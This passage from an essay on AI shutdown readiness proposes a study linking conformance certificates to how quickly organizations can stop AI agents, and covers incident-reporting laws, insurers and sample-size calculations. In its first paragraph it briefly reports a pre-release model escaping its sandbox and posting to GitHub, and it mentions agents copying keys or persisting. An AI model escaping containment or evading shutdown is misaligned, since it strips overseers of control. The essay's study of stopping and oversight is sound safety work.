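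A partial stop halts or reverses only part of a system, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o and Google suspended Gemini's images of people. In July 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Staff made these decisions under real pressure, which drills can only imitate, but each case is evidence mainly about the mechanism they used. A quick rollback shows that a company can decide fast and replace a model, but it is little evidence of whether the company could find every key an agent had copied.

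The timings of near misses are useful, but their number is a poor measure of performance. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that raw incident counts create perverse incentives. A team that loses its bonus over near misses will soon stop recording them. FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* similarly describes staff who hesitate to raise problems that would hurt a metric. A supplier that has recorded thirty near misses and usually noticed them within three minutes may well be a safer choice than one that has recorded none.

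### What regulators and insurers could supply

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. According to the text of the law published by CounselStack, the reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form doesn't have to include how long the developer took to stop the system, so researchers can't expect stopping times from this source unless officials add them. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

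The law's threshold is a larger obstacle. According to a California State Assembly analysis, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing in August that the July 2026 hack "did not meet the threshold". A harm threshold reasonably spares a small office from trivial reports, but it also excludes most successful stops, because an agent that staff halt in time usually injures nobody. A researcher using the resulting database would therefore see mainly failures.

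In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, though they are not yet law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). If the three states asked for the same six times on their forms, the reports would be much easier to combine.

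*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. European officials can also request information from companies directly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials would learn more by requesting time-stamped logs than by requesting policies again.

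Insurers may be better placed than regulators to test the link, because they can collect data on both conformance and outcomes. An insurer can ask for a customer's certificates when it sells the policy and later sees whether the customer makes a claim. If the policy covers business interruption, the insurer also has a reason to establish how long an outage lasted. But the length of an outage is closer to time to restore than to time to stop, since an agent can do damage while the service appears to be running normally. Insurers also don't see losses too small to claim. To measure time to stop, an insurer could offer a discount to customers who agree to a supervised drill. It would have little reason to publish the results, though, because knowing which customers are risky gives it an advantage over its competitors.

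### The missing study

*Predictive validity* is how well a score or certificate predicts the outcome it is taken to indicate. Universities test it when they check whether applicants with higher entrance scores earn better grades. For AI, researchers would check whether organizations with better conformance documents later stop their systems faster.

Researchers would first record each organization's certificates and have trained graders score its framework. Within the next six months, controllers from outside the organization would run an unannounced drill, planting a standard kind of fault in a live agent. The outcome measure would be the time to a confirmed stop, up to a limit of, say, four hours. The controllers shouldn't know the organization's score, because knowing it might lead them to accept a doubtful report that the agent had stopped.

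Some organizations will still have a copy of the system running when the time limit is reached. The researchers should rank these organizations as tied for slowest, because leaving them out would remove the worst results. Ranking every organization by stopping time also keeps one very long stop from dominating the analysis.

The comparison should adjust for size, sector and type of system. A large bank probably has more certificates than a small online shop, but it also has more places where an agent could keep running unnoticed. Without adjustment, that could make certificates look harmful. Recording the score before the drill prevents the simplest form of reverse causation, which was a problem in the breach studies. An organization may still have earned its certificate after an earlier failure, so the researchers should also ask about past incidents.

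Researchers should also ask every organization when it last stopped the system and how long that took. If the answers predict the drill results and the certificate doesn't improve the prediction, customers have little reason to consider the certificate, because anyone can ask the same questions for free.

Recruitment is likely to be the hardest part. Managers who agree to a surprise shutdown probably expect it to go well, so the sample could be mostly well-prepared organizations and miss a link that exists among the rest. A regulator could require participation, or a large customer could write it into its contracts. Otherwise, the researchers should at least publish the conformance scores of the organizations that refused.

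This design would show whether certified organizations stop their systems faster, but not whether certification is the reason. To find that out, the researchers could offer free help with certification to a random half of the organizations that want it, and hold the drills a year later.

### How many organizations it would take

The necessary size depends on how strong a link the researchers want to be able to detect. For a correlation *r*, the usual approximation is:

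*n* ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh *r*)² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the link if it exists. The artanh function (inverse hyperbolic tangent) rescales the correlation so that its margin of error depends only on sample size.

| Correlation between score and speed | Organizations needed |
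|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 783 |
| 0.2 | about 194 |
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |

A correlation of 0.3 is a sensible target because a much weaker link would be little use to a customer. At 0.3, an organization with an above-average score has about a 60 percent chance of being faster than average, compared with 40 percent for one with a below-average score. If the predictor is a certificate that half the organizations hold, and times vary as much as in Benninghoff's simulation, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that certified organizations typically take 20 minutes and the others take 44.

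Eighty-five organizations is the minimum, because the result of a single drill depends partly on luck, such as who is on duty. If luck accounts for half the variation in the results, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.21, and the study will need about 173 organizations. With four drills at each organization, 107 would be enough. Adjusting for size, sector and system type would require a few more organizations.

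There are too few leading AI developers to test the link. Five developers can be ranked by drill speed in 120 ways. If documented conformance had no connection with speed, the chance that the conformance and speed rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed would be 2 in 120, or 1.7 percent. Including rankings that are one swap of neighbors away from either result raises the chance to 10 in 120, or 8.3 percent. Only a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would therefore be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and even a strong real link would often fail to produce one. The study has to recruit ordinary companies that use AI agents instead, and its results might not hold for the developers.

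### Deciding in advance what would count

The researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before the first drill. Otherwise, a company that sells certificates could describe any positive number as encouraging, and a skeptic could dismiss anything short of a perfect correlation. With 85 organizations, and positive numbers meaning that better documents go with faster stops, the rules could be:

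| Correlation found | What the 95% confidence interval excludes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or more | Zero | Supports predictive validity |
| 0.10 to 0.21 | Neither zero nor 0.3 | Undecided; repeat with more organizations |
| −0.21 to 0.09 | 0.3 | Counts against a useful link |
| −0.22 or less | Zero | Better documents go with slower stops |

Under these rules, the study has about an 80 percent chance of supporting predictive validity if the true correlation is 0.3, and nearly an 80 percent chance of counting against a useful link if there is no link.

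To support the link, the correlation should also remain after the adjustments. If it disappears once the researchers account for company size, the certificate mostly indicated that the company was large, which a customer could have learned without the certificate.

The published plan should also include the prediction that scores should predict time to decide better than time to detect or the share of instances reached, because documents mainly settle who may stop a system and when. If that is right, customers could trust the documents for the decision stage and test the others. If scores predict all the stages equally well, good documents probably indicate a generally well-run company.

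### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. The objection here is that companies will learn to produce good stopping times in drills without getting better at stopping a system in a real incident.

This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to certificates, which companies already treat as targets. A company can raise its framework score by writing a better document, but to do better in a surprise drill with an unfamiliar fault, timed by outsiders using the bank's records, it mostly has to notice faults sooner and stop its agents more completely. Some effort will still be wasted, for example if engineers practice only the kinds of fault the controllers are known to use. Varying the faults and having a second team repeat drills, like the repeat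 measurements in Gujarat, would limit this.

The objection applies more strongly to the study itself. Suppose the researchers find a correlation of 0.35 when the scores have no consequences for companies, and a regulator then makes a high score a condition for selling to hospitals. Within a year, consultants will be selling template frameworks that earn top marks, and companies that are slow to stop their systems will buy them. The correlation could then fall to zero even though the original study was right. The regulator should therefore repeat a smaller version of the study every few years and stop using the score if it no longer predicts the drill results.
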